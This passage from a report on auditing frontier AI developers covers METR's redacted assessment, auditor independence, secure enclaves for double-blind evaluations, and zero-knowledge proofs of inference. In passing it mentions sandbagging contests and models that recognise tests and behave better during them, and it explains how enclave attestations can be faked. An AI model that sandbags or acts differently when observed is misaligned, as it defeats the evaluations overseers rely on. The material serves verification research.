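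The largest project was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff time comes to roughly 1,100 hours, compared with 240 hours for the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest.

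METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure.

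Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions on 27 November. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. A legislature may therefore not get the evidence even if it promises confidentiality.

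Research speed may be unusually difficult to audit, because evidence about how a company improves its models is what its competitors most want. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

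### Depth and independence

When the evidence is secret, the public has to rely on the auditor's judgement and independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors.

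Money is less of a concern in METR's case. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. But METR needs companies to keep giving it access. In its report on the four-company pilot, it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the design of the exercise.

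Anthropic likens the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The team's access is similarly deep, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

METR's published findings have criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and public wording, which is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever the company does. But the findings can't show what METR chose not to investigate, or what it might have written if it didn't need Anthropic to invite it back. A legal right of access would address that concern better than placing more auditors inside the company.

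### Keeping the auditors' secrets

An auditor who learns a developer's secrets becomes a target for thieves and a possible source of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How We Protect Confidential Information*, 2026). For the most sensitive work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know what the models can do, when the tests will happen and which developer is taking part, and they refer to the work by codenames.

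Charnock and colleagues warn that auditors who serve several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This risk matters more now that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Codenames won't stop a researcher from remembering a useful training method. Giving each company its own clean team would reduce the risk, but a small organisation may not have enough specialists.

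Working on the developer's premises also exposes the auditor's secrets. OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff, who can bring some of their own tests. This helps OpenAI keep its files from leaving, but a company that manages a laptop can usually read what is on it. The biosecurity group's 300 questions would be no better protected there than if the group sent them through an ordinary API.

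## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who works through the developer's interface, or on the developer's laptop, has to trust the developer not to read the test. A secure enclave could remove much of the need for that trust. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Cloud companies already rent enclaves to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud company.

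### How an enclave works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts from two ways a dishonest cloud company could cheat a customer. The company could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one requested and return false results.

At the factory, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip, provided the secret numbers have not leaked.

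When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who reads the memory from outside should therefore find only scrambled data.

The enclave shows which program is running by using hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file they were computed from. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs the hashes to produce a statement called an attestation. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To make sure the attestation is fresh, the customer also chooses a new random number that the enclave must include in it. The attestation also contains a new public key, which the customer uses to encrypt data so that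 only this enclave can read it.

A customer can use a hash to check that the software hasn't changed, but not to learn what it does. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces exactly the same file, anyone can compile the code and compare the hash. One honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The chip's own lowest-level code is closed, so the customer still has to trust the chip maker about that code.

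Attestation verifies only what it measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, which found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after computing the attestation hashes, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to load other code while the attestation still looked correct.

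### How two parties share an enclave

The biosecurity group and the developer need protection from each other as well as from the cloud company. With the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, they would test the model on the 300 virus questions like this:

1. One party rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. Both parties request the attestation and check it.
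3. If their code has to fit together, each uploads a mock version of its secret material, such as made-up questions or a dummy model, for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The group uploads the questions and its scoring code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

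The parties have to choose carefully which results the group receives. If the group received full sets of logits, it could work out the model's width, just as it could through an API. A single score reveals much less.

Step 5 is difficult because the code may be secret too. The developer's code reveals the model's design, and the group's code reveals what the group is looking for. But any secret program consists of small operations that aren't secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers in PyTorch, a public software library. Each party can black out parts of its code, and a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an agreed allow-list. If no operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't either. The list for the group's code must also exclude operations that would leak the model through the result.

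### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that manages these uploads and approvals. It first tried the approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes the trial, which used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's secret tests. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes, of which transferring the data and running the test took only 71 seconds. The participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they had no real secrets to protect.

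In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud, had no GPU (the kind of chip that normally runs large models), so they compressed the model to fit.

| | Enclave, no GPU | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
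|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) A short test would still be inexpensive. If the model answered each of the 300 virus questions with 200 tokens, the enclave would take about nine hours and cost only about $3.50. Enclaves that include a GPU should be far faster, and Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 percent for the computing overhead.

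The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 GPU on Google's cloud. Isaac and colleagues describe the model as "frontier class", which is somewhat too strong for a small model from 2025.

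Two outside groups tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

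According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither group could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the responses to their own test. The technical paper omits the scores and the number of prompts, so it is evidence that the arrangement can run, but not of how safe Gemini is. All its authors belong to organisations that took part.

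### How much the pilot relied on Google

Trask and colleagues say their framework provides "cryptographic guarantees" that the developer doesn't receive the prompts. Their discussion of the pilot shows that AVERI also had to trust Google in several ways.

Gemini runs on proprietary Google code, and replacing it with open-source operations would have taken too much engineering for this project. As a result, the testers could not inspect all the code that handled their prompts, and the allow-list did not cover all of it. AVERI knew about these gaps and accepted them. The enclave's operating system has public source code and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because each uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

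A bigger problem is that the cloud operator in this pilot was Google, which also owned the model and was the party the prompts had to stay hidden from. The scheme assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't collude against the user, which is reasonable when the operator has no interest in the test. The 2024 pilot avoided this problem by using Microsoft's cloud, although a developer with valuable weights may not want to put them on another company's machines, even encrypted.

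Recent attacks suggest that a cloud operator might be able to fake an attestation without the chip maker's help. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access to a server can use it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker could then run an AI model without protection while the attestation still looked genuine, even on Nvidia's protected GPUs. The Gemini pilot used Intel's enclave technology.

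A software update is unlikely to stop these physical attacks. Intel and AMD both regard them as outside what their enclaves are supposed to resist, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that enclave designers have tended to trade resistance to physical attack for speed. The customer therefore has to trust the cloud company to guard its servers.

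None of this suggests that Google tried to read the prompts. With an ordinary API, an employee could have added the prompts to a training set by mistake. Such accidents seem common. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined. An enclave makes an accident much less likely, but it gives weaker protection against a developer who is determined to cheat and has physical access to the hardware.

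### Deeper tests and larger models

AVERI and Singapore's institute ran black-box tests, sending prompts and collecting answers. An enclave could in principle run white-box tests too, which could be more valuable than hiding benchmark prompts. For example, the biosecurity group could train the model on one of its own questions to bring out hidden abilities, as in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest, without revealing the question to the developer. The enclave could delete the altered model afterwards. None of the three trials included such a test.

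Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it would take at least 13 such GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that H100s don't encrypt their own memory or the links between GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do encrypt the links, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. Encryption doesn't hide when the GPUs exchange messages, though, and according to the 2024 pilot's write-up, these timings could reveal details of a model's design.

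### Proving which model answered

Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to catch a developer who passes an audit with one model and then sells another. The audit enclave publishes an attestation that ties the model's hash to the audit and its result. Customers then use the model through a second enclave, which loads only weights with the same hash. The design also lets a developer audit a compressed model and sell the full one, which weakens the link between the audited model and the one sold. In their tests, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model.

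Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model answered without relying on trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic idea: a company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. In the notation of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, it works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment C_W, a short string computed from the weights W. Nobody can feasibly find different weights that match it. In a zero-knowledge system, the string also reveals nothing useful about W.
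2. The auditor chooses an input x and a random seed r, which fixes any random choices the model makes.
3. The developer computes the output y = F(W, x, r), where F stands for all the model's calculations. It sends y with a proof that weights matching C_W produced it.
4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing W.

It may seem odd that the auditor can check a calculation without repeating it. A simple case shows how. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B gives C. Doing the multiplication again takes about n³ steps. Instead, the auditor can pick a random list of numbers v and check whether

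A(Bv) = Cv

which takes about 3n² steps. If n is 4,000, that means 48 million steps instead of 64 billion. When C is wrong, a random v from a large enough range will almost certainly expose the error. Real proof systems also use random challenges, but the developer answers them using committed values, so the auditor never needs the matrices themselves. A zero-knowledge system hides those values as well.

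If the developer proves its outputs against the same cryptographic commitment to the model's weights during the audit and after release, the auditor can rule out a swapped model. But the developer still sees the test, because it needs the input to compute the answer. A proof also wouldn't expose a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, because the same weights would produce both kinds of behaviour.

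Proving an ordinary model's computation is also awkward because its arithmetic involves rounding, and the results can change slightly with the hardware or with how the server groups requests. Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the two versions give the same most likely next token 86.3 percent of the time, and the whole-number version scores 81.8 percent on a general-knowledge test, down from 83.2 percent for the original. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so customers would have to get that version too.

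### What proofs cost

In 2024 Waiwitlikhit and co-authors presented ZkAudit, which lets a developer prove that it trained a model on a committed dataset and then answer auditors' questions about the model or data without revealing either. They demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Proofs for language models have since become much faster. The figures below for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), those for DeepProve from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and those for Sable and FlashProve from Solberg.

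| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, without a GPU | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches | Yes |

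The times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware and the coverage of each proof differ. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, uses only about 16 billion of Maverick's weights for any one token. By default, each proof checks one token of output, though an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

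The money and time these proofs take are already manageable for an audit. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If each of the 300 virus questions and its answer fit within that length, proving all of them would cost about $19 and take less than eight hours on one GPU.

Proving every reply to every customer would take far more computation. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. An auditor could instead pose as an ordinary customer and later demand proofs for a random sample of the replies. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of replies, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This works only if the developer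 can't tell which customers are auditors.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a check that follows a path through the model's calculations instead of proving all of them, which takes much less computation. Recording the calculations takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, each check reveals the weights along the path, so the method is poorly suited to closed models.

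Proofs about training are less developed than proofs about a model's answers. They could eventually test the developer's claim that it removed virology papers from the training data, which proofs about answers cannot do. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights, taking 131 seconds for the largest. But that covers a single challenge of 512 tokens, and developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.
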